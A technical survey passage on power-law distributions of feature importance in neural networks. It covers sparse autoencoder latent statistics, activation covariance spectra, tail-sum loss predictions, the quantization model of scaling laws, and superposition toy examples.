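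### How autoencoders bend the curve

All these curves rank latents, and an autoencoder can distort the importance of the underlying features in several ways.

Dead latents make the tail of the curve appear to end too early, because a rare feature with no working latent is missing from the curve even though the network still represents it. The size of this effect is uncertain even within a single paper. Sarkar and Deka report that 15–40% of latents died during training at layers 12 and 16 of Pythia, but by their final counts only 11–13% of latents fired less than once per 100,000 tokens.

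Some autoencoders, like the ones for Pythia, are trained with a penalty on the sum of the activations. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, note that this penalty can make activations systematically too small, and they avoided it by keeping a fixed number of latents active instead. This shrinkage steepens the tail when importance is measured by mean squared activation. In the simplest case, the penalty subtracts the same amount from every activation. If that amount is 0.1, an activation of 10 loses 2% of its square, while an activation of 0.2 loses 75%, so weakly active latents look less important than they are.

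Feature splitting is harder to correct for. As an autoencoder grows, several narrower latents often replace one broad one. If every feature split into four equally frequent latents, the exponent would not change, because every rank would be multiplied by four and every frequency divided by four. But uneven splitting changes the shape of the distribution. For example, if only the most common features split, the head becomes lower and flatter.

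Peter and Søgaard found signs of splitting in Gemma. The exponents they measured were slightly smaller for larger autoencoders. When they kept only the top 10,000 or 16,000 latents of each autoencoder, the one with 32,768 latents gave better reconstructions than the one with 65,536. They suggest that splitting had spread the importance of each feature over more latents in the larger autoencoder, so the same number of latents covered less.

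Absorption occurs when features form a hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give the example of golden retrievers, which are dogs. The accurate solution has one latent for dogs and another for what distinguishes golden retrievers from other dogs, and both fire when the text mentions a golden retriever. An autoencoder can activate one fewer latent by using the second to represent both properties, so that the dog latent doesn't fire.

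Suppose that 1% of tokens are about dogs and a tenth of those are about golden retrievers. After absorption, the frequency of the dog latent falls from 1% to 0.9%. If the two features have perpendicular directions and the same strength, the mean squared activation of the golden-retriever latent doubles, because it now represents both features. If many breed latents absorb the dog feature, the dog latent could lose most of its frequency. Absorption therefore moves importance from general features to specific ones, usually from the head of the distribution towards the tail.

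Dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, are at the top of the frequency curve. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these latents are just by-products of training. They removed the dense latents' directions from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned far fewer dense latents than an autoencoder trained after they removed the same number of other directions. The dense latents therefore seem to reflect something in the network, such as a token's position in its sentence.

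Dense latents still distort the count, because most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two of them to represent a quantity that can take either sign. If the quantity is positive on half the tokens and negative on the rest, it appears as two latents at 50% instead of one feature at 100%. Sun and colleagues also found that 40% of the dense latents at this layer were partly aligned with directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts, though some of them influence how confident the model is. The most frequent latents therefore may not be the ones that matter most for the loss.

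Researchers could measure these distortions on artificial data, where the true features are known. The benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, some of them arranged in hierarchies, and none of the autoencoders they tested recovered the features perfectly. They set the exponent for firing frequency to 0.5. Researchers could compare that exponent with the one for the trained latents, then repeat the experiment with other values to see how far each type of autoencoder shifts it.

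### An indirect check from reconstruction error

A different estimate avoids ranking latents altogether. Suppose that an autoencoder with N latents captures the N most important features perfectly and misses the rest. Its squared error is then the tail sum of mean squared activation, which for β above 1 and a very long list is roughly

C · N^(−(β−1)) / (β − 1).

If the error falls as N^(−a), then β = 1 + a. Michaud and colleagues derive the same relation for features that are either on or off.

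Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that gives the error of autoencoders on GPT-4 from the number of latents and the number kept active per token, k. The exponent a is 0.017 + 0.042 ln k, which is 0.16 for k = 32 and 0.25 for k = 256. That would put β between 1.16 and 1.25. O'Neill and colleagues trained much smaller autoencoders on embeddings of scientific abstracts, with one vector per abstract. Their values of a ranged from 0.12 to 0.18, again rising with k, which would put β between 1.12 and 1.18. Both ranges of β lie within Peter and Søgaard's range for mean squared activation in Gemma.

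This agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The features of a network do not depend on k, the number of latents an experimenter keeps active, so if a depended only on their importance, it would be the same for every k. The GPT-4 formula also has a term that does not depend on the total number of latents, whereas a tail sum should shrink to zero as latents are added. For k = 32 this term is about 0.20. With 16 million latents, the rest of the predicted error is only about 0.10, so the term accounts for two thirds of the total. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that the fit comes from a single layer, five sixths of the way through the model.

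If autoencoders use many latents to cover common features that need several dimensions, the exponent a may instead reflect the geometry of those features, not how fast importance falls.

A positive a also doesn't prove that β is above 1. Suppose a network has ten million features with β = 0.9. As the autoencoder grows from 10,000 to a million latents, the tail sum falls by 59%, giving an average exponent of 0.19. The curve would bend downwards on a log-log plot, but over a short range of sizes it could easily be mistaken for a power law with β = 1.19.

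## Measured variance along directions in activation space

Researchers compute a covariance spectrum directly from a layer's activations, so dead or split latents cannot distort it. Its exponent β describes how fast variance falls from one principal direction to the next. Published values for language models mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.3, a range that includes the Zipf's law exponent of 1. But several of these spectra clearly do not follow a single power law, and the exponent changes with the layer, the range of ranks and the network width.

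### From activations to a spectrum

To get the spectrum of a layer of width m, one records N activation vectors, subtracts their mean from each, and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix X. The covariance matrix is

S = XᵀX / (N − 1),

an m × m table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions, and its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_m are the variances along them. N has to be much larger than m, or the smallest variances come out too small.

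If the layer represents independent features with directions of length one, the covariance matrix is approximately

S = Var(f₁)w₁w₁ᵀ + Var(f₂)w₂w₂ᵀ + … + Var(f_F)w_Fw_Fᵀ.

When the feature directions are perpendicular, each one is a principal direction, and the spectrum lists the features' variances from largest to smallest. In superposition, the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, because there are more features than dimensions.

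Suppose a layer of width 1,024 has 28,700 features, about as many as the latents Sarkar and Deka counted in Pythia-410M. Suppose also that the features' directions are random and their variances follow Zipf's law. The features ranked below the 200th then hold 46% of the total variance. Because their directions are random, together they add about the same variance to each of the 1,024 dimensions, nearly as much as the variance of the 200th feature. The first few principal directions would each match one feature. Later ones would mix features of neighbouring rank, and past about rank 200 the spectrum mostly reflects the many small features and is much flatter than Zipf's law.

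Correlated features instead make the head of the spectrum steeper. If a hundred features tend to be active together, part of their variance merges into one large principal direction. The exponent of a spectrum can therefore be higher or lower than the exponent of the underlying features.

### How many directions a layer uses

Two numbers are common summaries of a spectrum. The participation ratio is

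(λ₁ + … + λ_m)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_m²).

The entropy-based rank first converts the variances into shares pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + … + λ_m) and then takes

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio and the entropy-based rank both equal k. They differ when the nonzero variances are unequal. If one direction has half the total variance and 1,000 others share the other half equally, the participation ratio is 4 and the entropy-based rank is 63. The participation ratio depends almost entirely on the largest variances, while the entropy-based rank also depends on the many small ones.

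Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, used both to study feed-forward networks, the parts of a language model that expand each activation vector into a wider hidden layer and then compress it again. They trained LLaMA-style models with about 70, 130 and 250 million parameters, with hidden layers one to eight times as wide as the input vector. The table compares the narrowest and widest versions.

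| Model | Hidden width | Participation ratio | Entropy-based rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 512 → 4,096 | 11 → 46 | 112 → 975 |
| 130M | 768 → 6,144 | 14 → 53 | 135 → 1,257 |
| 250M | 768 → 6,144 | 20 → 80 | 221 → 1,777 |

Increasing width eightfold raised the participation ratio about fourfold and the entropy-based rank eight- to ninefold. Across all eight widths, the participation ratio grew as width to the power 0.41 to 0.60, and the entropy-based rank as width to the power 0.87 to 1.07. Jha and Reagen conclude that extra width mostly adds low-variance directions.

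The participation ratios are noisy, however. In the 250M model, the ratio was 65 at twice the input width and 23 at six times. The confidence intervals for the ratio's three growth exponents are wide, and all include 1, which would mean growth in proportion to width. The evidence for slower growth comes more from the agreement among the three models than from any one fit.

The directions added by widening a feed-forward layer can be useful even if they have low variance. When Jha and Reagen normalised the feed-forward weights of a 250M-parameter model to keep training stable, quadrupling the hidden width lowered perplexity from 28.9 to 24.3.

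They also mention that LLaMA activations typically have β between 1.1 and 1.3, without giving the ranks they fitted. This range can be roughly checked against the participation ratio and entropy-based rank. At a width of 3,072, a pure power law with β = 1.1 has a participation ratio of 25 and an entropy-based rank of about 190. With β = 1.3, the values are 10 and about 56. At that width, the 130M and 250M models had participation ratios of 25 and 29, close to the value for β = 1.1, but their entropy-based ranks were 582 and 717, three to four times the value for β = 1.1. The head of the spectrum therefore fits an exponent near 1.1, but the tail holds much more variance than that exponent predicts.

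The spectrum must flatten as the layer widens, because the participation ratio and the entropy-based rank both grew far more than they would with a fixed exponent. If β stayed at 1.2 while the width increased from 768 to 6,144, the participation ratio would rise by only about a fifth and the entropy-based rank would only double. An exponent measured in a wide teacher network may therefore be too low for a narrow student.

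### Exponents during training

Because one line rarely fits a whole spectrum, *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) fits short stretches of it. The paper uses ranks 100 to 200 for language models with 12 layers, 200 to 400 for 36 layers and 400 to 800 for 48 layers, assuming that larger models have learned more features and that the unlearned tail starts later in the spectrum. In the plotted examples, the exponents early in training range from about 0.6 to 1.

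They varied the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update of its weights. Models trained with different batch sizes reached the same loss with visibly different spectra, so the loss does not determine the exponent. The early exponent also predicted how much text a model would need to reach the target loss, and models with flatter tails needed less. The rank correlation between the early exponent and the amount of text averaged 0.97 within families of 12-layer models and 0.95 in the larger models. The 36-layer families had only four batch sizes each, so a single family could be in perfect order by chance one time in 24, but this is unlikely to happen repeatedly across families. The prediction worked best in the deepest layer they recorded. In early and middle layers, the correlation was weak or had the wrong sign.

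Their simplest theoretical model gives a reason not to assume that such exponents measure importance. In this model, a network learns many patterns that matter equally for the task, but at different speeds. A pattern learned at speed κ has variance (1 − e^(−κt))² after training time t. Patterns learned quickly soon have variance close to 1, while the slow ones still have about (κt)². If speed falls with rank as i^(−q), the tail of the spectrum is a power law with β = 2q. A spectrum recorded partway through training can thus rank patterns by learning speed rather than by importance.

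### Exponents in the final layer

The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final layer's activations, so variance there should be easier to connect to predictions. In *From Geometry to Generalization*, Kim, Song and Yun (2026) recorded these activations at 20 million positions in English web text for the open models OLMoE and Qwen3, both with a final width of 2,048. They grouped the positions by the token that came next, averaged the vectors in each group, and computed the spectrum of the averages, which isolates the variance that separates one next token from another. The exponents were 0.958 for OLMoE and 0.933 for Qwen3. The exponents for variance within groups were less uniform, reaching 1.37 for one token in OLMoE and 1.26 for one in Qwen3.

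The estimate for OLMoE stayed between 0.957 and 0.958 across six checkpoints from the last phase of training. This rules out much random error but not systematic error. The fitted line gives all 2,048 ranks equal weight, so the tail largely determines its slope. The averages also give each token equal weight, including tokens that occurred only once. The average for such a token is a single vector that keeps all its within-group variation, so within-group and between-group variance are partly mixed.

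### Attention outputs and the residual stream

Spectra also differ between parts of the same block. Attention and feed-forward layers each add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, recorded 10 million vectors each from the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096. The effective rank was about 60% of the width for attention outputs and about 90% for the other two. They found the same difference in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

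These percentages seem to contradict the results of Jha and Reagen, whose entropy-based ranks were at most 43% of the layer's width. Much of the difference comes from how rank is defined. Wang and colleagues took the entropy of the singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. This gives the tail far more weight than using variances does. For the same power law with β = 1.2 in 4,096 dimensions, their formula gives a rank of about 2,600, while the formula based on variances gives about 110. Wang and colleagues also excluded extremely long vectors, which in some models would otherwise concentrate most of the variance in one direction.

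If the variances followed power laws, an effective rank of 60% would correspond to a β of about 1.2, and 90% to about 0.7. But the variances of attention outputs don't follow a power law. About 75% of their singular values exceed a hundredth of the largest one, compared with only about 40% for a power law with the same effective rank. The actual singular values stay higher for longer and then drop sharply.

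Wang and colleagues traced the drop to the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads. The variance along any direction of the combined output equals the variance of the heads' outputs along the corresponding direction, multiplied by the square of the factor by which the matrix scales that direction. The variance of the heads' outputs largely determines the top of the spectrum, while shrinkage by the matrix causes most of the fall in the tail.

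The shape of the spectrum also affects estimates made with sparse autoencoders. Across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, activations with a lower effective rank produced more dead latents. In an autoencoder with a million latents trained on attention outputs, initialising the latents in the directions with the most variance and changing the optimiser reduced dead latents from 87% to less than 1%.

### Singular values of logit matrices

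*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) applied the same kind of analysis to a model's outputs rather than its activations. It built a matrix from about 10,000 text openings and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia. Each row corresponds to an opening, and each column to a continuation paired with one of 50 likely next tokens. Each entry is the log-probability of that token after the opening and the continuation, minus the average log-probability over all tokens.

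The singular values of this matrix fell roughly as a power of rank. For OLMo-7B the exponent was 0.536, so β = 1.07 for the squared singular values. Most of the other trained models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mamba, also had exponents slightly above 0.5. This spectrum is more firmly linked to predictions than activation variance is, because the total KL divergence between the original and approximated predictions is at most half the squared error in the matrix.

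An exponent of exactly 0.5 is a threshold. The best approximation of rank r keeps the r largest singular values σᵢ and drops the rest, so its squared error is

σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … .

If σᵢ falls as i^(−a), this is a tail sum with β = 2a, and a = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1, the boundary between a finite and an infinite total. When a > 0.5, the share of the total that a rank-r approximation misses falls roughly as r^(−(2a−1)), so a fixed rank achieves a given accuracy for a matrix of any size. When a < 0.5, the required rank grows in proportion to the number of rows. This would be infeasible for the matrix of all possible texts, because its size grows exponentially with text length.

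When the exponent is this close to the threshold of 0.5, the fixed rank can still be enormous. In an infinite matrix that followed the exponent 0.536 exactly, capturing half the total squared size would take about 8,600 directions, and capturing 90% some 40 trillion. It is also uncertain whether the exponent would stay above 0.5 in larger matrices. Golowich and colleagues expect the same law to hold for them, but note that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows. A further fall of 0.04 would take OLMo-7B below 0.5.

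### Power laws without training

A power-law spectrum could arise without any training. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, proved that a layer with random weights can inherit the power law of its input. Their theorem covers inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose variances fall as i^(−β) with β above 1, and a layer that applies a polynomial of degree p to random combinations of the input's components. The j-th variance of the layer's output is then of the order

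((log(j + 1))^(p−1) / j)^β.

The exponent is the same as the input's, apart from a logarithmic factor.

When the products of components in a degree-p polynomial are sorted by variance, they follow nearly the same power law as the original components. This is because a product of the components ranked i₁, …, i_p has a variance of about (i₁ × … × i_p)^(−β), and the number of products with i₁ × … × i_p below X grows as X(log X)^(p−1), only slightly faster than X.

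The logarithm noticeably affects the fitted exponent at realistic sizes. For an input exponent of 1.31, fits between ranks 11 and 200 gave exponents of 1.06 to 1.17 after a quadratic or cubic layer. The theorem does not cover ReLU, but ReLU also preserved the exponent in simulations, at least over the top of the spectrum.

Language models probably receive a power law in the same way. If each word in the vocabulary has a random vector, the covariance of the input is a sum over words, weighted by word frequency. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so the top of the covariance spectrum would roughly follow it too, even before training.

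Paquette and colleagues tested how much training changes the spectrum by comparing untrained and trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They fitted each layer's spectrum between ranks 11 and 200, because in trained networks the first ten or so directions mainly separate the ten classes. The images themselves had an exponent of 1.35.

| Network | Flattest layer, untrained | Flattest layer, trained | Last layer, trained |
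|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 layers | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.53 |
| Convolutional, 4 blocks | 1.05 | 0.56 | 1.46 |
| ResNet-20 | 1.13 | 0.33 | 1.40 |

In every layer of every network, trained or untrained, the variances fell close to a straight line on a log-log plot, with an R² of at least 0.97. The straight line is therefore no evidence that training ranked the features. The slope is more informative, because training made it flatter in the middle layers and steeper in the last one. In ResNet-20, the flattening was far greater than 0.26, the most that a single random ReLU or tanh layer caused.

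The objection also holds only partly for language models. Golowich and colleagues measured the logit matrix of OLMo-1B before its first training step and found an exponent of 0.374, or β = 0.75. The untrained model already had unequal singular values, but training moved the exponent across the threshold. The feed-forward layers that Jha and Reagen studied also changed during training, and the relation between rank and width in their 130M model stabilized only after about 5,000 steps.

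## Predicting the loss from dropped features

Given a ranked list of importances, researchers can add up the importances of the features that don't fit in a narrower network to predict how much it loses. The calculation is the same for latents, principal directions and skills. When β is close to 1, as many published values are, small changes in β or in the length of the list greatly change the prediction.

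### The tail sum

Suppose a layer keeps the k most important of its F features perfectly and loses the rest. A kept feature adds nothing to the loss, and a lost feature adds its full importance, C · i^(−β). The extra loss from narrowing is therefore the tail sum

L(k) = C · [(k + 1)^(−β) + (k + 2)^(−β) + … + F^(−β)].

The area under the curve x^(−β) between k and F approximates the sum in brackets, and overshoots it by less than k^(−β), the term for the last kept feature. For any β other than 1, this gives

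L(k) ≈ C · (k^(1−β) − F^(1−β)) / (β − 1),

and for β = 1 it gives

L(k) ≈ C · ln(F/k).

If β is above 1, the term with F shrinks towards zero as the list grows. For a long enough list,

L(k) ≈ C · k^(−(β−1)) / (β − 1),

so the loss is itself a power law in k, with exponent β − 1. Doubling the number of kept features halves the loss when β = 2, but lowers it by only 13% when β = 1.2.

If β is below 1, the term with F is larger, and the loss grows without limit as the list gets longer. The share of total importance lost is then roughly 1 − (k/F)^(1−β), which depends on the fraction of features kept, not on their number. At β = 1, the share is about ln(F/k) / (ln F + 0.58), which also rises with F.

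The table gives the share of importance lost when a layer keeps its top 3,000 features.

| β | 30,000 features | 300,000 features | Endless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 52% | 76% | 100% |
| 1 | 21% | 35% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 7.5% | 12% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The length of the list matters even at β = 1.2, where the lost share more than doubles between the first column and the last. At this β, the simple power law is accurate to within about 10% only if F is at least 100,000 times k. With 30,000 features and 3,000 kept, a log-log plot of the loss has a local slope of −0.54 instead of the −0.2 predicted by the simple power law. Estimating β by adding 1 to the absolute value of that slope would give 1.54 instead of 1.2.

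The tail sum can also be computed by adding up measured importances directly, without assuming a power law. Sarkar and Deka did this for Pythia-410M. They converted each student's width into k using an estimate of how many features fit per dimension. Their predicted loss floor falls about a thousandfold as width increases from 128 to 1,024.

### How many features to keep

An engineer may instead start from an acceptable loss. Let ε be the largest share of importance that the network may lose, and let Z be the sum of i^(−β) over all F features. Setting the tail sum equal to ε times the total and solving for k gives

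k ≈ (F^(1−β) + ε(β − 1)Z)^(−1/(β−1))

for β other than 1, and k ≈ F · e^(−εZ) for β = 1.

For a long list with β above 1, k is proportional to ε^(−1/(β−1)). Cutting the acceptable loss to a tenth requires keeping 10 times as many features at β = 2, 100 times as many at β = 1.5 and 100,000 times as many at β = 1.2. For β below 1, k is roughly F · (1 − ε)^(1/(1−β)), so the network has to keep most of the list.

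The next table applies the formula to exponents that researchers have published for sparse autoencoder latents, again assuming 30,000 features.

| β | Measurement | Share lost if 3,000 are kept | Features needed to lose at most 10% | Features needed to lose at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | Frequency, Gemma 2, about 32,000 latents | 63% | 23,500 | 29,300 |
| 0.74 | Frequency, Gemma 2, about 16,000 latents | 48% | 20,500 | 28,900 |
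| 1.03 | Mean squared activation, Gemma-2-2B, lowest value | 19% | 8,500 | 26,400 |
| 1.27 | Mean squared activation, Gemma-2-2B, highest value | 5% | 680 | 16,400 |
| 3.05 | Mean squared activation, Pythia-410M | below 0.00001% | 2 | 6 |

Peter and Søgaard's lowest and highest exponents describe the same layer, but the number of features needed for a 10% loss differs twelvefold between them. The doubtful exponent for Pythia would imply that two features are enough.

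Fitting a power law to a curve that bends causes a larger error than uncertainty about β does. A straight-line fit to the log-normal curve that could account for the Gemma frequencies gives β = 1.08. Keeping the top tenth of 30,000 features loses 15% of the total under a true power law with that exponent, but 53% under the log-normal curve. Adding up the measured values is therefore much safer than fitting an exponent and extrapolating.

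### Dropping directions

For principal directions, the tail sum is a theorem about squared error. Take the matrix X from the covariance calculation, whose N rows are activation vectors with their mean subtracted. A singular value decomposition writes X as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where vᵢ is the i-th principal direction, uᵢ lists how far each activation vector extends along it, scaled to length one, and σᵢ is the singular value. Truncating X to rank r means keeping the first r terms. The terms are perpendicular to each other, so their squared sizes add without any cross terms, and the squared error is

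σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + σ²_m.

The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem states that no matrix of rank r is closer to X than the one that keeps X's r largest singular values. The squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. Each square is N − 1 times the variance along its direction, so the error is a tail sum with the exponent of the covariance spectrum. The number of singular values equals the layer's width. If the variances in a layer of width 4,096 followed Zipf's law, keeping the top half of the directions would lose 7.8% of the variance.

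Engineers usually compress the weight matrices, not the activations. Truncating a weight matrix A minimises the error in the weights, but the error that matters is in the matrix's output. *Large Language Model Compression via the Nested Activation-Aware Decomposition* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction. Given activations X, one finds a matrix S with SSᵀ = XᵀX, truncates the product AS, and multiplies the result by the inverse of S. The squared output error on X is then exactly the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values of AS. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem applied to AS shows that no matrix of the same rank does better on those activations, although the paper calls this solution sub-optimal.

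The guarantee holds only for the data used to compute S. A model compressed using one collection of text can degrade more on other languages or tasks, so Lu and colleagues use some of the available rank to approximate the part of the original weights that the initial compression misses. Squared error can also predict the loss poorly, as Quemy found in the final layer of GPT-2 small.

### The quantization model

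The best-known use of the tail sum is the quantization model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 to explain why loss falls as a power of model size. They assume that predicting text requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. They also assume that a network has either learned a quantum or not, that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that how often the i-th quantum is needed falls as i^(−β), with β above 1.

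Suppose each token depends on at most one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on the token from b to a. A network that has learned the first k quanta then has an average loss of

a + (b − a) · k^(−(β−1)) / ((β − 1)ζ(β)),

where ζ(β) is the sum of i^(−β) over an endless list. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, k is proportional to model size, and the excess loss falls with size to the power −(β − 1).

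For training data, they assume a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a quantum. With D examples, the rarest quantum that meets the minimum has a rank proportional to D^(1/β), so the excess loss falls as D^(−(β − 1)/β). Hutter had derived the same exponent for a learner that needs only one example of each item.

The result depends little on the assumption that all quanta are equally helpful. If a network that lacks the right quantum predicts according to overall frequency, missing a rarer quantum increases the loss more each time it is needed, and the total loss gains an extra term proportional to k^(−(β−1)) log k.

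Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial problem with 500 tasks. In each task, a network had to decide whether three particular bits out of 100 had an odd sum. The task frequencies had β = 1.4. Networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units learned more tasks as they got wider, roughly in order of frequency. The loss on any one task dropped suddenly at some size, while the average over all tasks fell smoothly. The exponents matched the predictions only roughly. Loss fell as the number of training steps to the power −0.45 instead of the predicted −0.29, and the exponent for parameters was below the prediction at small β and above it at large β.

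To list the quanta in language models, the team used gradients, which measure how the loss on a token would change if each weight changed slightly. Tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same part of the network. The team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, grouped them by gradient similarity, and ranked the groups by size. Many groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence.

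The loss of the six smallest Pythia models the team tested fell with parameter count to the power −0.083, so the group sizes should have had a β of about 1.08. The measured β was 1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. The team estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and considered the two values to be in rough agreement.

This is a weak test because the loss exponent is β − 1. A β between 1.04 and 1.44 allows loss exponents from 0.04 to 0.44, which covers most published scaling laws. On the artificial problem, the same method gave a β of about 1.1 instead of the true 1.4.

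### The same result for kernels

The formula also appears in the theory of kernel regression, which predicts the value of a new input from its similarity to known examples, as measured by a function called the kernel. Very wide neural networks can behave like kernel regression, so theorists use it as a solvable model of them. A kernel has a ranked list of patterns, called modes, each with an eigenvalue.

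*Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) showed that the expected error is a sum with one term per mode. The terms for modes with large eigenvalues shrink faster as the number of training examples grows.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) calculates the loss when eigenvalues fall as i^(−β) and the function to be learned gives every mode the same weight on average. If a model learns the first n modes from n examples and none of the rest, the remaining error is the sum of the other eigenvalues, which falls as n^(−(β−1)). (The paper prints the constant in front as β − 1, but the integral gives 1/(β − 1). The exponent is unaffected.) A longer calculation that doesn't assume this sharp cutoff gives the same exponent. The loss also falls with the same exponent as the number of parameters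 grows, and simulations on images of handwritten digits agree.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) covers the more general case of unequal weights, where a function depends more on some modes than on others. If the eigenvalues fall fast enough, the error is roughly the function's total power in all modes after the first n. The eigenvalues determine the order in which the modes are learned, but the loss exponent comes from how much the function depends on each mode. Ranking directions by variance creates the same mismatch between order and importance when the loss depends on something else.

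Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied lists of finite length by generating data from a hidden space with a limited number of dimensions. The usual scaling laws held only while the training set size and the number of parameters were both much smaller than the number of hidden dimensions. When the power law in the data ended, the improvement in loss levelled off. They do not know how large the hidden space is for real images or text, which is the same problem as not knowing F.

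The kernel theory and the quantization model make different predictions about how loss falls with more training data. With β = 1.4, both predict a loss exponent of 0.4 for parameters, but for training examples the kernel theory predicts 0.4 and the quantization model 0.29. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from earlier studies and found them too messy to show which prediction is right.

### Later evidence

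Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, derived the exponent β − 1 without assuming that a network learns each fact completely or not at all. In their model, a network divides a capacity of C bits among facts whose frequency falls with rank i as i^(−β), and the error on a fact shrinks exponentially with the bits spent on it. Under the best division, each of the roughly C most frequent facts still adds a loss of about C^(−β). Together they add about C^(−(β−1)), the same order of magnitude as the loss from all the rarer facts.

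They also trained language models of several sizes on synthetic facts about individuals. When the facts' frequencies followed a power law, small models learned only the common facts, and larger models also learned rarer ones. Each model had a frequency below which it failed to learn facts, even with ample training. When all individuals were equally common, the loss stayed nearly flat until the model reached a critical size, then dropped sharply. These experiments are good evidence that networks can use limited capacity for the most frequent facts, though the facts were much more separate and uniform than the contents of ordinary text.

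*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quantization model to training that repeats the same text. Repetition supplies no new rare skills, so both the number of parameters and the amount of unique text limit k. The quantization model does not specify how the two limits combine, so the paper adds their reciprocals, which gives a smooth formula to fit to measured losses.

Other work disputes that a power law in the loss implies one in the features. The random-walk experiments in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* are one counterexample. Bahri and colleagues also argue that if the data vary smoothly over a d-dimensional surface, and a larger network divides that surface into finer pieces, the loss falls as a power of network size with an exponent proportional to 1/d. This argument does not involve separate skills. A measured loss exponent is therefore not enough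 to show that a network drops features in order of importance.

### When the assumptions fail

The tail sum relies on three assumptions that can each fail. The first is that the losses from dropped features add up. This fails for features that matter only in combination, like the four bits whose sum had to be classified as odd or even, where the tail sum would be four times the true loss. Tokens that depend on several features seem to be common. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes rather than just one. Their quantization model can account for this if each feature contributes separately, but not if features depend on each other. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the model for leaving such dependencies largely unexplored.

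The second assumption is that the network either keeps a feature perfectly or loses it. This fails for features that a network represents better and better as it gives them more capacity. In their later paper on sparse autoencoders, Michaud and colleagues simulated a list of features with β = 1.5 in which only the most frequent feature behaved this way. The best allocation of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, because the first feature took nearly all the rest. If the error on every feature falls as n^(−c), where n is the number of latents assigned to it, and c is smaller than β − 1, the total loss falls with exponent c, so β no longer determines the exponent. A network can also keep features imperfectly because they overlap. In the toy networks of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), the loss followed the tail sum when features overlapped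 little, but not when all of them shared the available dimensions.

The third assumption is that the network keeps features in order of importance. If the other two hold, any other choice of k features gives a loss higher than the tail sum. The loss rises most when the network misses one of the most important features. Under Zipf's law with 30,000 features, a network that keeps 3,000 but misses the most important one loses 30% of the total importance instead of 21%.

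A network might learn features out of order of frequency if some features depend on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If a common task depends on a rare component, a small network may learn neither. In the artificial problem with 500 tasks, no task depended on another, but the results for model size were still noisier than those for data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the random starting weights partly determined which tasks a network learned.

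## How many features fit into a layer of a given width

The tail sum is a function of the number of kept features, k, but an engineer who narrows a network chooses its width, m. Without superposition, k can be at most m, but superposition allows k to be much larger, by a factor that depends on how often features are active and on the decoder.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case. Two independent features are each on (value 1) with probability p and otherwise off (value 0), and the layer has a single dimension. A dedicated code stores the first feature and always reads the second as zero. It errs whenever the second feature is on, so its expected squared error is p. An overlapping code stores the difference,

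h = f₁ − f₂,

and reads the two features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is on, h is 1 or −1 and both readouts are right. If both are on, h is zero and both readouts are wrong. The expected squared error is therefore 2p², which is less than p whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.01, the overlapping code has a fiftieth of the dedicated code's error.

The comparison slightly favors the overlapping code, because the dedicated code could guess the second feature's average instead of zero. That would lower the dedicated code's error to p(1 − p) and move the break-even point to p = 1/3. But if the overlapping code can also use its best guess when h is zero, it again has the lower error at every p below 1/2.

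The advantage depends on the ReLU. The best linear readout of h explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Its total error is p(1 − p), the same as the dedicated code's error from predicting the average, so overlapping has no advantage with a linear readout.

### Sparsity and importance in the toy model

Suppose the second feature has importance I, at most 1, while the first has importance 1. Dropping the second now costs I · p and overlapping costs (1 + I)p², so overlapping is better when

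p < I / (1 + I).

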